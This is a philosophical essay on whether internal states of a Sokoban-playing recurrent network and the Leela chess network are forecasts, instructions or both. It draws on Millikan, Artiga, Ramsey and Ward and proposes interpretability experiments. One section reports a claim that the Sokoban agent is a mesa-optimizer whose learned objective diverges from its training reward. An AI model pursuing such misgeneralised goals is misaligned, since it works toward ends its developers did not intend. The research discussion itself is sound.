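Her account of intentions starts from the need to save space. Suppose that a person's brain already holds a representation of what she is definitely going to do, and that this representation guides her actions. She also has to take this settled future into account when she decides what else to do. A second copy for that purpose would be wasteful, so Millikan thinks it would be better to use the same one again. An intention to be at the dentist at three gets a person to the dentist, and she also relies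 on it when she turns down an invitation for half past two. Here the two contents coincide. If *g* is a goal and *e* is a future event, the sequence is

*g* → representation → *e*

and the representation both describes and directs *e*.

Grice and Velleman also held that intending involves believing, but they were explaining what an intention is. Millikan treats the double role of intentions as a fact about how human brains work, so a differently built agent might lack it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the Sokoban network uses its plans as both forecasts and instructions.

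One of her examples from language is a university catalogue stating that professors will hold office hours every day during registration week. Professors can read the sentence as an instruction, and students can plan around it. The path channels may similarly have two uses, since they guide the agent's pushes and probably also supply the estimate of future reward.

The table sets her two examples beside the most natural pushmi-pullyu reading of each network.

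| State | What it describes | What it directs |
|---|---|---|
| Hen's food call | There is food here | Come here and eat |
| Intention to be at the dentist at three | She will be at the dentist at three | Be at the dentist at three |
| Activity on h4 in Leela | After the knight move and the capture, the rook can give checkmate on h4 | Play the knight to g6 |
| Right arrow in the Sokoban network | The agent will push the box right from here | Push the box right from here |

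The Sokoban arrow could also be read as perception-like, both describing an open route to the target and directing the push that follows it. The board with two equally good routes is evidence against this reading, as it was against the winning-line claim, because the network suppresses one set of arrows even though both routes are open.

Taufeeque and colleagues also used a simple statistical model to predict each channel's activity on a square from the square's contents (the agent, floor, a box or an empty target) and the later movements there. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66.4% with the real activity, but this fell below 20% when the model used only the squares' contents. So an arrow does not simply reflect what is on its square. This is weaker evidence against the perception-like reading than it looks, because an open route depends on the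 layout of the whole board, which the model left out.

Millikan's argument from saving space is weaker for a trained network than for a brain. The Sokoban network has 20 channels for box movements: three for "up", six for "down", five for "left" and six for "right". Some of this duplication separates near moves from distant ones, but training clearly did not minimize it. The network has room for one set of channels that guides the agent and another that records what the agent will do. If researchers found such a division, the network would have a pair of states instead of one state with two functions.

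### Planning around one's own plan

An agent that uses its plan as a description should fit its other decisions to that plan. Researchers could test this by changing one part of the plan, leaving the board and the goal alone, and checking whether the rest of the plan changes to stay compatible with the changed part.

The test has to separate planning around a decision from carrying it out. A person with a dentist's appointment at three carries out her intention by leaving the house at half past two, and plans around it by refusing an invitation for the same time. An instruction is enough to explain why she leaves the house, but the refusal makes sense only if she also expects to be at the dentist.

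In Sokoban, editing a box's route usually also changes the agent's path and next move. These changes are the network carrying out its plan, so successful edits do not count as passing the test.

The word "definitely" in Millikan's account also implies that a settled part of a plan should stay as it is while the unsettled parts change to fit it. If two parts adjust to each other equally, the network is still working out both, and neither is a settled future that constrains the other.

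### Boxes whose routes cross

In levels where two boxes cross the same square, the network keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is done. Taufeeque and colleagues traced the delay to a gate that the later push's signal depends on. The short-term channel for the earlier push holds that gate down until the earlier push happens.

The long-term channels take no part in the winner-takes-all competition, so the network can hold a later push without the present one erasing it. Millikan mentions a comparable idea from the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod. Imagining a movement involves some of the same brain area as making it, and Jeannerod suggested that people imagine a movement without making it by inhibiting the normal connections to the muscles. The later arrow in Sokoban likewise represents a push, but its connection to action remains blocked.

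In these levels, one part of the plan controls only the timing of another. The later arrow was there all along, and the network might have chosen the same route for the second box wherever the first one was going. The network can make the second box wait for the first without planning the second route around the first.

Two results from Bush and colleagues come closer. In the level where two boxes first had routes to the same target, one route switched as if the network had counted that target as taken. But nobody had edited either route, so the network's picture of the board could have caused the change without the other box's plan being involved.

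Their corridor experiment did involve an edit, and adding an arrow for the agent's later walk often led the network to reroute the first box. This is the kind of result needed to pass the test, with the agent's path in place of a second box's. But every solution to those levels includes the walk, so the arrow may have been a hint to the solution rather than a fixed point that the network planned around. Researchers could separate these explanations by imposing a detour that no solution needs. If the network then rerouted the box to make room for the detour, it would be treating its own future path as given.

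A more direct experiment would edit one box's route and observe another's. Suppose a level has two boxes, A and B, and two targets, and either box can go to either target. The network initially routes A to the left target and B to the right one. Researchers then edit A's path channels so that its route leads to the right target, and hold the edit in place while the agent stands still, so the picture of the board doesn't change.

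If the network plans around its own plan, B's route should switch to the left target before anyone has touched a box. If the arrows only direct pushes, both boxes may keep their routes to the right target until A is sitting on it and the picture changes. Several details would matter:

- The routes of A and B should have no arrows on the same square, because arrows on one square suppress each other whether or not the network uses them as descriptions.
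- As a control, researchers should also move A to a different route that ends at its original target. B's route should then stay as it was.
- They should repeat the experiment with the boxes exchanged. If B's route gives way to A's but A's does not give way to B's, the network has settled A's route and is fitting B's around it.

A positive result could also come from a simple mechanism that weakens any route to a target that another route has already reached. In a harder version of the experiment, the edit would send A to a square where it blocks B's only short way to a different target. B's route could avoid that square in advance only if the network used information about where A would be. It is unclear how the network would do this, because the known kernels follow one moving box and take their obstacles from the picture and from channels that mark fixed features. If the result were positive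 in the easier version but negative in this one, that would suggest that the network uses its plans as descriptions only in a narrow way.

### The third move in Leela

As in the corridor experiment, Leela uses a later step in choosing an earlier one, since activity on h4 affects whether it plays the knight to g6. But Leela could not plan around the rook move to h4 as if it were already settled, because many first moves would be compatible with it. The knight move stands out because it makes the rook move strong, so Leela has to use the information conditionally: if the knight goes to g6 and the pawn captures, the rook gives checkmate.

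The third move is also not settled when Leela computes it. Black may reply differently, and Leela starts again from the new position on its next turn. In positions with two promising first moves, Leela holds information about the third move of each line, although at most one line will be played. Similarly, a person can compare two possible appointments before intending to keep either.

The perception-like pattern fits Leela better. The rules and the position of the pieces make it true that the rook can give checkmate after the capture, and the resulting activity on h4 helps bring about a different move, the knight's. The network has no known state for wanting to win that it would have to combine with this information. Millikan also applies the label "pushmi-pullyu" to states that produce other such states. This fits the activity on h4, which can affect the choice of move only through the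 activity on the knight's squares, from which the network computes the score.

But the directive half of this reading is weak. When a hen finds food in a different place, the chicks go to that place, so differences in what the call describes correspond to differences in what the chicks do. In chess, though, different third moves can support the same first move. The activity on h4 is also only one of several influences on the score. It may be more like evidence used to compute that score than an instruction to move the knight.

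Researchers could look for a closer correspondence by transplanting activity instead of damaging it. They would find a position with two possible sacrifices, each preparing checkmate on a different square, and alter the board so that neither works. They would then copy in the activity for one checkmate square at a time from the original position. If copying each square's activity raised the probability of only the matching sacrifice, differences in activity on the later squares would correspond to differences in the first move. That would support the comparison with the hen's call, but it would not rule out that the activity is only a description, because a network that always aims to win could use a description in the same way.

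### Whether tracing a route is inference

The hen's call works without practical inference, but the Sokoban network extends routes across the board and abandons those that run into walls, often before the agent has moved. If this is inference, the arrows may be too sophisticated for Millikan's category.

Pruning resembles practical inference when it is written out in words. The network plans to take the box along a certain route, but a wall blocks the route, so the network drops the plan. This combines a premise about what to do with a premise about how things are. Extending a route has a similar form. The plan is to push the box right from here, and a box that moves right arrives on the next square, so the plan continues from that square.

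But the network reaches these results by addition. The negative value at a wall goes into the same channel that holds the arrows, where it already counts against moving a box that way. Nothing in the network corresponds to a neutral belief about the wall that is then combined with a desire. The bee that ignores a dance pointing to water is similar. Its response depends on a second fact, but that doesn't show it has the all-purpose reasoning that Millikan denies to chicks.

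It also matters whether the computation happens in producing such a state or in using it. Millikan's point concerns how a creature uses the state, and she places no limit on how elaborate the process of producing it can be. A hen may search for a long time before she calls. Much of the network's extending and pruning likewise happens while it is still forming its arrows. Once there is an arrow on the agent's square, the network converts it into a move in a fixed way.

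That answer is incomplete, because arrows also help to produce other arrows. But Millikan's account also requires intentions to be used in further reasoning. A person can plan around an appointment only by using her intention to keep it when she makes other decisions. The ban on inference can therefore mean only that an intention doesn't need a separate belief or desire before it can guide action, and the intention can still help in working out the rest of a plan. Extension and pruning make the hen a poor model for the Sokoban network, but the arrows can still be like intentions.

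### Artiga's argument that the category includes everything

Philosophers have begun to apply the category to other neural networks. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory argues that word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words, are pushmi-pullyu representations. On this account, their descriptive contents are facts about the contexts in which words appear. If bee dances, word embeddings, arrows and perhaps the activity on h4 all belong to the category, it is reasonable to ask what the category excludes.

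Millikan would answer that many human beliefs only describe and many desires only direct. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that her theory rules out both. He starts from a definition that he thinks many of her followers would accept, in which a representation stands between a producer and a consumer. The producer's function is to help the consumer by making the representation when a certain condition holds. The consumer's function is to bring about some effect, and the simplest explanation of how it has done so in the past must include that condition. For example, when a beaver senses danger, it splashes the water with its tail, and other beavers hide. Hiding has helped beavers in the past because danger was near, so the splash represents danger.

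His argument has four premises:

1. Every representation stands between a producer and a consumer of this kind.
2. For every state in that position, there is a condition that explains the consumer's success, and an effect that the state has the function of making the consumer produce.
3. A state describes the condition that explains the consumer's success.
4. A state directs the effect that it has the function of making the consumer produce.

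Together these premises imply that every representation both describes and directs. They come from the theory's account of what representations are, so the conclusion applies to every possible representation. This is awkward for Millikan, who thinks that pure beliefs and desires developed from pushmi-pullyu states, because her theory makes such beliefs and desires impossible. Artiga thinks this removes the main reason to prefer Millikan's view to a simpler one, on which states like the hen's call only describe.

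He considers the objection that a representation may help its consumer without having the function of making the consumer do anything in particular. He replies that a representation can help a consumer only by contributing to what the consumer has the function of doing. Without some definite effect, nobody could tell which condition the representation describes, either.

Another objection is that a belief, unlike a splash, does not lead to any one kind of behaviour. Artiga imagines that some beavers respond to the splash by hiding, some by running away, some by going to protect the burrow, and some by stopping to think about what to do. The splash still represents a predator, because all these responses are useful only when one is nearby. But working out the content this way requires knowing which responses to include. Artiga concludes that there is a definite set of effects after all, and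 by premise 4 that set is the directive content.

Millikan might instead restrict the category to basic representations. Artiga replies that she would then need an objective difference between basic and sophisticated representations that explains why only the basic ones have two contents. Such a difference is hard to find because Millikan regards the two as parts of a continuum. She also includes some sophisticated states, such as human intentions, in the category. Artiga leaves open whether his argument is a reason to give up the category or to revise the theory.

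If he is right, calling the states in either network pushmi-pullyu representations adds nothing to saying that they have content in Millikan's sense. This would also apply to the Sokoban channels that mark targets, so a mark would both describe a target's position and direct the network to extend a route from it. Defenders of the instruction view could then no longer claim that some channels supply only facts and others only instructions.

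However, the argument does not show that every representation is like an intention. The condition in premise 3 and the effect in premise 4 can differ, as in the hen example, where the condition is food and the effect is coming to the hen. They are the same only if some consumer brings about an event that the same or another consumer depends on for its success. So even if every state in the Sokoban network has two contents, it is still an open question whether the network plans around its own plan.

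### Replies to Artiga

In 2023, Millikan published a comment on Artiga's paper in the journal *Erkenntnis* (*Curriculum Vitae*, 2024). She says that his conclusions rest on misunderstandings of her position, and that he leaves out central features of her theory that are incompatible with his argument.

Millikan's 1995 definitions already give a reason to reject premise 4. On Artiga's account, a state directs any effect that it has the function of producing, whereas Millikan requires the effect to be the state's own satisfaction condition.

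For example, the belief that the umbrella is in the closet can help a person stay dry or work out whether Susan has returned it, depending on her desires and other beliefs. Artiga could group all such effects into a set, but the belief does not show the person how to bring about that set. Premise 2 can therefore be true of the belief while premise 4 is false.

She could question premise 3 in a similar way. For Millikan, a descriptive state has to adapt its consumer to the condition it describes. Any consumer needs some conditions to hold to succeed, and a desire for water can lead to success only if water is available. But the desire can be the same whether the water is in a glass, a river or a tap, so it does not adapt anyone's movements to where the water is.

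This reply limits which representations count as both forecasts and instructions. The arrows in Sokoban still count if they pass the test of planning around a plan, because different arrows lead to different pushes and other parts of the network would rely on those same pushes. The channels that mark targets may not count. If a mark has several uses that depend on what else is happening, it is more like the belief about the umbrella. Leela remains a doubtful case because nobody has shown that differences on the third move's square correspond to differences in the first move.

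Another reply to Artiga defends the category without defending Millikan's theory. It starts with the many simple organisms that adjust their behaviour to their surroundings without inference. A belief and a desire cannot explain this, because the organism would have to combine them by inference. The explanation therefore requires a single state that both reflects the surroundings and sets the behaviour, whichever theory of content is right. If Millikan's theory implies that every representation is of this type, then on this reply the problem is with the theory, not the category.

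This defence makes the category much smaller. It gives pushmi-pullyu representations a clear role in simple organisms, but little or none in explaining perceived opportunities for action, human intentions or language. It also treats them as borderline cases of representation, because they function without inference. Neither network is a good example of this smaller category, because Leela's choice depends on 15 layers of computation and the Sokoban network may revise a route several times before the agent makes a push.

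A state in this narrower category can still take part in some inferences, but a creature can't separate its two contents and use the description alone as a premise for something else. For the activity on h4, separating them would mean using the fact that the rook can give checkmate without that fact favouring the knight move. An arrow that works like an intention has no separable contents, because it describes and directs the same push. The network could still use the arrow in two places, probably move selection and the reward estimate, without having separate states for the forecast and the instruction.

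## The view that they carry no content about the future

The forecast, instruction and pushmi-pullyu views all assume that the states in these networks are about later moves. One empirical reason to doubt this is that the states may reflect only features of the present board that tend to go with certain later moves. Another reason is philosophical, and would remain even if every experiment had worked perfectly. The states might reliably precede and cause later moves without representing them, just as a falling domino precedes and causes the fall of the next one without representing it.

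### Patterns on the present board

Chess players learn many rules of thumb that need no look-ahead. One is that a knight fork, which attacks two pieces at once, is often good. Jenner and colleagues point out that a network could learn to favour forks from their geometry alone, without working out what it will capture next.

*Evidence against learned search*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends this idea to the whole case for look-ahead in Leela. It argues that all the evidence fits a network that has learned "multi-move patterns", which are complicated patterns that include the ability of certain pieces to reach certain squares later. In the knight puzzle, the pattern might combine four facts about the current board: a knight can reach g6, only a pawn can capture it there, that pawn shields the king, and a rook can get to h4.

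In this puzzle, the pawn still blocks the rook's line to the king, so the pattern has to include the pawn's departure. A simpler version, in which the network just marks h4 as a square where a rook gives checkmate, cannot be right here.

The choice of puzzles makes the pattern-recognition interpretation harder to dismiss. Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solves and that have one best line, so anything that identifies the right first move also identifies the right third move. A probe might therefore succeed by detecting a familiar type of sacrifice.

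Sandmann and colleagues removed part of this worry by repeating the experiments on 8,648 puzzles that Leela gets wrong. In these puzzles, the right move ranks first in the output read from some earlier layer, but another move ranks first in the final output. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect. In 61.6% of the puzzles, removing the one weight in head L12H12 that connects the third move's square to the first move's square had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights. The probe for the third move reached 79%, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

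So the evidence does not depend on Leela choosing the right move. But these puzzles are still special because they have one best line, and because Sandmann and colleagues kept only those where Leela would find the solver's later moves after the right first move. It remains unknown how often Leela does anything similar in ordinary positions.

The best evidence against the pattern reading comes from the piece-movement heads. When a rook makes the third move, the network's choice of first move usually depends on information that the rook heads move out of a square the rook has not yet reached. If the network registered only where the pieces stand now, it would be odd for connections that follow rook moves from that square to matter so much.

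This shows that the network uses the lines along which a rook would act from the square, but not that it treats the rook as having moved there. A square can be a good place for a rook even if no rook can reach it, and the same heads could carry that information. The geometry is already in the network's input, which lists for each square the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move. Jenner and colleagues themselves expect these heads to have simpler uses unrelated to look-ahead.

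Researchers could test this in the knight puzzle by adding a white pawn on f4, which would stop the rook from reaching h4 without affecting the line from h4 to the king. If the rook heads still carried the same information out of h4, that information would concern a weakness near the black king. If the information changed, it would depend on whether the rook can reach h4.

Someone who thinks the network only recognises patterns could accept either result, since "a rook can reach h4" is also a fact about the present board. But a pattern that includes every condition for the rook move to work after the capture is present in exactly the positions where the conditional forecast is true. By Millikan's criterion, such a pattern would have a truth condition about a later move, because it helps the network score the knight move only if the rook move would be strong. Recognising a pattern is compatible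 with expecting something later, as when a farmer recognises a type of cloud and expects rain.

The pattern reading is a real alternative only if the patterns are cruder than this, working in familiar positions and failing elsewhere. The LessWrong essay draws a similar contrast, arguing that an algorithm can generalise because it can take different inputs. Cruz suggests studying Leela on positions outside its training data, or on chess with slightly different rules. If the state on h4 still matched the third move in those tests, crude patterns would be an unlikely explanation.

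The pattern reading is much weaker in Sokoban. On the board with two equally good routes, the arrows end up marking one, although nothing about the board favors it. Researchers can also redirect a box by imposing different arrows on the same board, which should not work if the arrows only reflected the board's features.

### Whether the Sokoban agent searches

It may seem that the Sokoban agent's arrows can be about the future only if the agent searches, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) concluded, with low confidence, that their agent does not search in the strict sense of choosing between several plans by their predicted value.

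They had tried and failed to train a probe to read a plan's value from the network's activity. They also compared the agent with A\*, a standard search algorithm that extends whichever partial plan has the lowest estimated total cost. If the agent worked similarly, extra waiting time should help most on levels where A\* examines many positions, but they found no such relation. They saw the arrows for one route replaced by those for another, but found no evidence of two plans at once. They accept that the agent might search in a way these tests would miss.

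Bush and colleagues use a looser standard, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They describe the process as parallel bidirectional search because several routes grow at a time, from both boxes and targets. Their evidence that the agent evaluates plans is qualitative, based on examples like the blocked corridor, where a better route replaces one that would not work.

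They also saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and measured how well probes could read the arrows in each copy and how many more levels the copy solved when it had five extra steps to wait. Both measures rose together. This fits the idea that the agent uses its arrows to benefit from extra time, but both might also have risen because the network was getting better at the game.

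Unlike the earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that the agent can represent two routes for one box at the same time and has a mechanism that picks one. They list four parts of a search algorithm: a way to represent positions, a transition model, a rule for deciding which positions to explore next, and a value function for choosing a plan. They argue that the agent has a counterpart to each. The counterpart to the value function is the strength of the activity in the path channels.

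They conclude that the agent is a "mesa-optimizer", a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a learned system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. In their view, what the agent has learned to value differs slightly from what its training rewarded. Training penalised every step, but the strength of a route's activity does not depend on its length.

Much of this disagreement is about definitions. The agent compares routes by the strength of their activity, and a longer route can be chosen if it connects to the target first. This probably doesn't count as comparing predicted outcomes. Dropping a route that runs into a wall is closer to evaluation, because it depends on something that would happen along the way, but it only separates possible routes from impossible ones. The strongest claim is that the agent is a learned optimiser. That would require the activity to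 work as the agent's own measure of success, and the evidence for this is mostly a resemblance.

A network can carry content about the future even if none of these claims is true of it. If it traced one route from each box, never compared that route with another and had no measure of success, its arrows could still be forecasts of pushes or instructions to make them. Similarly, a visitor who writes down the only directions anyone offers has a plan without having searched for one. The arrows only need to correspond to later pushes and be used by some part of the network because of that correspondence.

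Whether a network compares options by value matters for one stronger reading, in which an arrow means that a push is the best available. Clear evidence of search would also be strong evidence against the view that the states have no content about the future, since a network can hardly compare the outcomes of two routes without representing those outcomes.

### Ramsey's challenge

Activity that spreads along a route may not represent the route at all. The philosopher William Ramsey (not the Frank Ramsey of the caterpillar example) thinks that people often ask what a state is about without first asking what it does that makes it a representation. He calls explaining this the "job description challenge".

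Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, explains that a good answer to the challenge has to fit the things people ordinarily call representations, such as maps and memories, without being so easy to satisfy that almost everything counts as one.

Ramsey mainly criticizes what he calls the receptor notion of representation. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes a receptor as something "set up to be set off by a stimulus". Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, lists some of Ramsey's examples: cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, cells in a frog's brain that respond to flies, and the mechanism that detects prey in a Venus flytrap. In Ramsey's view, scientists call such things representations because particular conditions reliably activate them.

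Ramsey objects that responding reliably to something is not enough to represent it. The immune system reliably responds to infections, but nobody thinks that its function is to represent them. If a reliable response were sufficient, the claim that thinking involves representations would mean only that it involves states triggered by specific conditions, which is true of many mechanisms and explains very little. Ramsey therefore regards receptors as relay switches, which pass on an effect without representing its cause. In *The receptor notion and its problems*, Ramsey (2009) contrasts them with the states that classical computational theories of the mind posit, whose role, he thinks, does justify calling them representations.

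An arrow in Sokoban cannot be a receptor for the push it corresponds to, because that push has not happened yet and so cannot have caused it. The state on h4 is more open to Ramsey's objection. If Leela has learned to detect patterns, the state could be a receptor for an arrangement of pieces on the current board. Ramsey would then deny that it represents even that arrangement, let alone the rook's move.

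One reply to Ramsey is that receptors can be representations in the right setting. *Representation Re-construed* adds that people ascribe such representations only to systems they think of as organisms. This would explain why scientists talk about a frog's representations without drawing the absurd conclusions that Ramsey fears. This account is of little help with Leela or the Sokoban agent unless one thinks of a game-playing program as an organism.

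A better reply for Sokoban appeals to a role that Ramsey accepts, in which someone reasons about one thing by working on another that stands in for it, as an engineer does with a simulation of a bridge. Ward reports Ramsey's suggestion that such reasoning can lead to two kinds of conclusion. The engineer may conclude that the bridge is like the simulation, or that the builders should make the bridge like the simulation. The second kind of conclusion gives the stand-in directive content.

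The arrows fit this role fairly well, because the network can use them to compute a box's route before the agent touches the box. Leela is a weaker case because nobody has worked out its look-ahead algorithm in as much detail.

Facchin raises a difficulty for replies of this kind. A structural representation has parts arranged like the parts of what it represents, as on a map. Many philosophers think such representations meet Ramsey's challenge, but Facchin argues that at least some receptors satisfy even the most demanding account of them. If so, the map-like layout of the arrows is not enough to make them representations. The argument that they are representations would have to rest on how the network revises its routes before acting on them.

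### Triggers

In discussing receptors, Ramsey asks whether states that seem to describe things really represent anything. Ward asks the same question about states that shape what a system does. Her counterpart to the receptor is the trigger, a state that reliably causes a specific behaviour without representing anything.

One of her examples is a nerve cell that runs from the spinal cord to a muscle. When the cell fires, the muscle tends to contract, but the firing is not a command to contract. Another example, from the philosopher Carolyn Price, is the heart. Its contractions cause the blood to deliver oxygen, but it would be strange to say that the heart tells the blood to do so.

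Ward's test for separating triggers from directives starts from what attributing content to a state is supposed to explain. If a state always produces the same behaviour, a simple causal explanation is enough. Attributing content becomes useful when a system reaches the same result in different ways as conditions change. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. The intention explains why these different actions would all end with the ingredient in the kitchen.

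She therefore holds that a directive state is a representation if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome, which means roughly that small changes in the state produce correspondingly small changes in the outcome.
- It could bring about that outcome through different behaviours.

The first condition excludes the brain activity that keeps a person balanced while throwing a ball. The throw depends on that activity, but so do many other actions, and the activity does not determine which of them the person performs. The second condition is about what could happen, so a brain state that has always made someone grasp objects with the same fingers still meets it if it would make her use other fingers after an injury.

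Price also links directive content to flexibility in a 2001 theory, which Ward reads in two ways. On the first reading, a state has directive content if the movements it leads to serve different functions on different occasions. People raise an arm to greet a friend or to shade their eyes, so explaining why someone raised an arm requires knowing the goal. The movement of blood always has the same function, so no goal needs to be represented.

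Ward objects that this makes the answer depend too little on what happens inside the system. A bacterium's tail may move it towards food at one time and away from danger at another. On this reading, representations would control the tail's movements, however simple the bacterium was inside.

On the second reading, Price adds that different internal states must prompt the movement on those different occasions. This avoids the problem of the bacterium, but it reverses Ward's own condition, which requires one state that can produce several behaviours.

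Price and Ward would both count the honeybee dance as directive, but for different reasons. Price's reason is that the same wing movements can serve to reach different places, depending on the dance that prompted them. Ward's is that one dance can lead to different flight movements, depending on the wind, and still bring the bee to the same place. They disagree about an animal whose navigation system always guides it back to its birthplace. Price thinks this system needs no directive content because its movements always have the same function. Ward thinks it could have such content if the same state made the animal swim in water and fly in air.

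The main difficulty for Ward's test is deciding when two behaviours count as different. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if those are different ways of moving the blood, the heart passes the test. She suggests two replies but is not fully satisfied with either. The purposes of the explanation might determine which differences matter, but then a state would be a representation only relative to those purposes. Alternatively, two behaviours might count as different only if the consumer of the state treats them as different. The problem is less severe in Sokoban, where the agent has only four actions and different sequences of them are easy to tell apart.

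### Ward's test applied to the two networks

The next-action channels in the Sokoban network are the clearest triggers. When the channel for "right" is active, the agent moves right, and the channel has no other way of bringing that about. A step to the right may also push a box, but it is still the same behaviour, and Ward requires different behaviours that lead to the same result. Researchers can control the agent almost perfectly by editing these channels, but on Ward's view this does not help to show that the channels are representations, because one would expect the same control from a trigger.

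Other philosophers would draw the opposite conclusion. In a tradition dating from David Lewis's 1969 work on signals, a signal is directive if its receiver always responds to it in the same way. The next-action channels would then be the most directive states in the network. Ward replies that philosophers in this tradition assume from the start that the signal is a representation, and ask only which kind it is. The same standard would count the heart as a representation if it were used to decide whether something is a representation at all.

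The agent-movement channels do only slightly better. A down arrow on a square makes the agent step down when it gets there, provided it is not pushing a box. The behaviour is the same whether the arrow takes effect now or in 20 steps. A whole path of such arrows leads the agent to a box, which is a more interesting outcome, but the path specifies each step. If a wall appeared and the agent went another way, it would be following new arrows, so no single state would have produced both walks.

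The box-movement channels have the strongest case for passing. If the "box right" channel is active on a box's square, the agent has to stand to the left of the box to push it right, and the network works out the path there from the agent's position. An agent that starts above the box needs a different route from one that starts below it, so the same arrow can lead to different sequences of steps that end with the same push. The arrow's contribution is also fairly specific, since changing its direction usually changes which way the box goes.

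This conclusion depends on counting the agent's walk to the box as part of what the arrow brings about. If only the last step counts, the arrow can move the box in just one way, by making the agent step right. Including the walk seems better because the network computes the agent's path partly from the box's route, but the experiments that edited these channels did not measure how the agent got to the box. Researchers could hold one box arrow in place, start the agent from several squares and block the shortest approach. If the agent still reached the correct side of the box each time, the arrow would clearly pass.

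The box arrows would also pass on the second reading of Price, because a step to the right may serve to push one box or to walk towards another, depending on which box's route prompted it.

Leela's final move scores fail Ward's test for the same reason as the next-action channels. A high score for moving the knight to g6 can help bring the knight there only by making that move more probable. In the full chess program, the scores guide the external search instead, so a high score makes the search examine the knight move more often, but this still doesn't give the score several ways of reaching one outcome.

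Failing Ward's test shows only that a state is not a directive representation. The final scores and the next-action channels concern the network's next move, so they matter little to whether it represents later ones. The state on h4 concerns a later move, but the forecast view does not require that state to direct anything. Ward's test therefore does not count against the forecast view of Leela, though Ramsey's argument about receptors might.

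## What uses the state later, and what training shaped it to do

For Millikan, the content of a state depends on which mechanism uses it and on which of its effects explain why states of that type exist. Both depend on how engineers built and trained the network, so these facts can help decide whether a state is a forecast, an instruction or both. An instruction to push a box needs a mechanism that could carry it out when the time comes. A forecast needs only a mechanism that depends on the forecast being right, and that mechanism may finish its work long before the event.

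### A third move that the state never reaches

Ward quotes the philosopher Patrick Butlin's definition of directive representations, which tell the systems that use them what to do. Jenner and colleagues describe how Leela receives each position as a separate input, so only the later part of the same pass uses the state on h4. At most, the state directs that later part to give the knight move a higher score.

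Someone who thinks the state is an instruction can reply that it causes the rook move indirectly. The state raises the score of moving the knight to g6. After the knight moves there and the pawn captures it, Leela finds the checkmate in the new position. Without the state on h4, Leela might have chosen another first move, and the position that allows the rook move would not have arisen.

That is a causal contribution, but a belief can make the same one. Suppose a woman books a holiday on the coast because she knows that she always swims when she stays near the sea. Her knowledge helps to cause the swim, but it is a belief about what she would do there, and she still decides whether to swim once she is on the beach. To show that the state on h4 is more than such a belief, the defender would need evidence that training kept such states because the later moves actually followed.

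### A plan that is still there when the push is due

The DRC carries its activity forward, and Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) measured how much it relies on doing so. Erasing the stored values of all 59 path channels reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing 37 path channels reduced it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for 37 non-path channels. The margins of error are below three points.

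However, the DRC often needs several steps to work out a route, so erasing its path channels at every step removes both the plan it has made and the time it needs to make one. Only losing a finished plan tests whether the arrows guide later pushes. Erasing the channels once, after the routes had settled, would isolate that loss. If the agent then hesitated or switched to another equally good route, that would show it had been relying on the stored plan.

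A cruder experiment tested where the network keeps its memory. Each layer carries two sets of numbers forward, a hidden state and a cell state. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average value at the start of every step, performance fell by about 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, which contains the path channels, the agent solved no levels. This failure is hard to interpret because the network never received such averages in training, but the 21% drop suggests that most of the useful memory is in the hidden state.

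The clearest link between an early state and a late push comes from levels where two boxes cross the same square, and a gate holds back the arrow for the later push until the earlier one is done. Suppose the first box will leave the square to the right and the second will later leave it downwards. Leaving out the labels for layer and time, a channel updates its cell state *c* and hidden state *h* as follows:

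*c*′ = *f* · *c* + *i* · *j*

*h*′ = *o* · tanh(*c*′)

Here *i* is the proposed new content, and the gate *j*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it enters the cell state. The numbers *f* and *o* scale the old cell state and the output. Before the first push, the long-term "down" channel already contributes to *o* in the short-term "down" channel. But the short-term "right" channel keeps *j* near zero, so almost no new content enters and the short-term "down" channel stays inactive. After the first push, the "right" arrow disappears, *j* rises, and the short-term "down" channel becomes active.

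The later arrow is therefore continuously connected to the mechanism that makes the push, unlike the state on h4. The evidence consists of averages over many squares, and the pattern is imperfect, since long-term activity falls after the first push for three of the four directions but not for "up". The tracing also doesn't show that the second push depends on the stored arrow, because the network might be able to rebuild the arrow from the picture. Erasing a long-term arrow just before the first push would test this.

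### A Sokoban agent without memory

Leela and the DRC differ in memory, training and game, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Residual networks (ResNets) trained on Sokoban help to separate these differences. A ResNet is a stack of layers in which each block adds its result to its input. The Sokoban ResNets play the same game as the DRC for the same rewards but, like Leela, keep nothing from one move to the next.

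Bush and colleagues trained a 24-block ResNet and found the same kinds of arrows in it. Probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's steps up to about the sixteenth. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network works out the boxes' routes before the agent's movements. In one level, the early blocks sent two boxes to the same target, and later blocks redirected one of them. In two of the four levels they illustrate, the tenth block contained a plan that would solve the level.

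They also edited the arrows in the levels with a short and a long route. When they made the edits four times as strong, those in the first block were very successful for both the agent and the boxes. In later blocks, edits to the agent's route worked better than edits to a box's route. So the arrows influence behaviour even in a network without memory.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained a different ResNet, with nine blocks. A probe that read all its layers predicted box directions with an F1 score of 84.5 out of 100, close to the 86.4 they found for the DRC on harder levels. It predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. The arrows did not become more accurate as the agent took more steps, as expected if the network recomputes them each time. Taufeeque and colleagues report only probe results for this network, so the evidence that a ResNet uses its arrows comes from Bush and colleagues.

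An arrow for a push 30 steps away therefore plays much the same role in a ResNet as the state on h4 does in Leela. It can help to choose the present move, but it is gone by the time the push is due. A navigation program that recalculates the whole route after every turn and announces only the next one works similarly. The fifth turn in any calculation helps to determine the first, but when the driver reaches the fifth turn, she follows a later calculation that probably gives the same turn.

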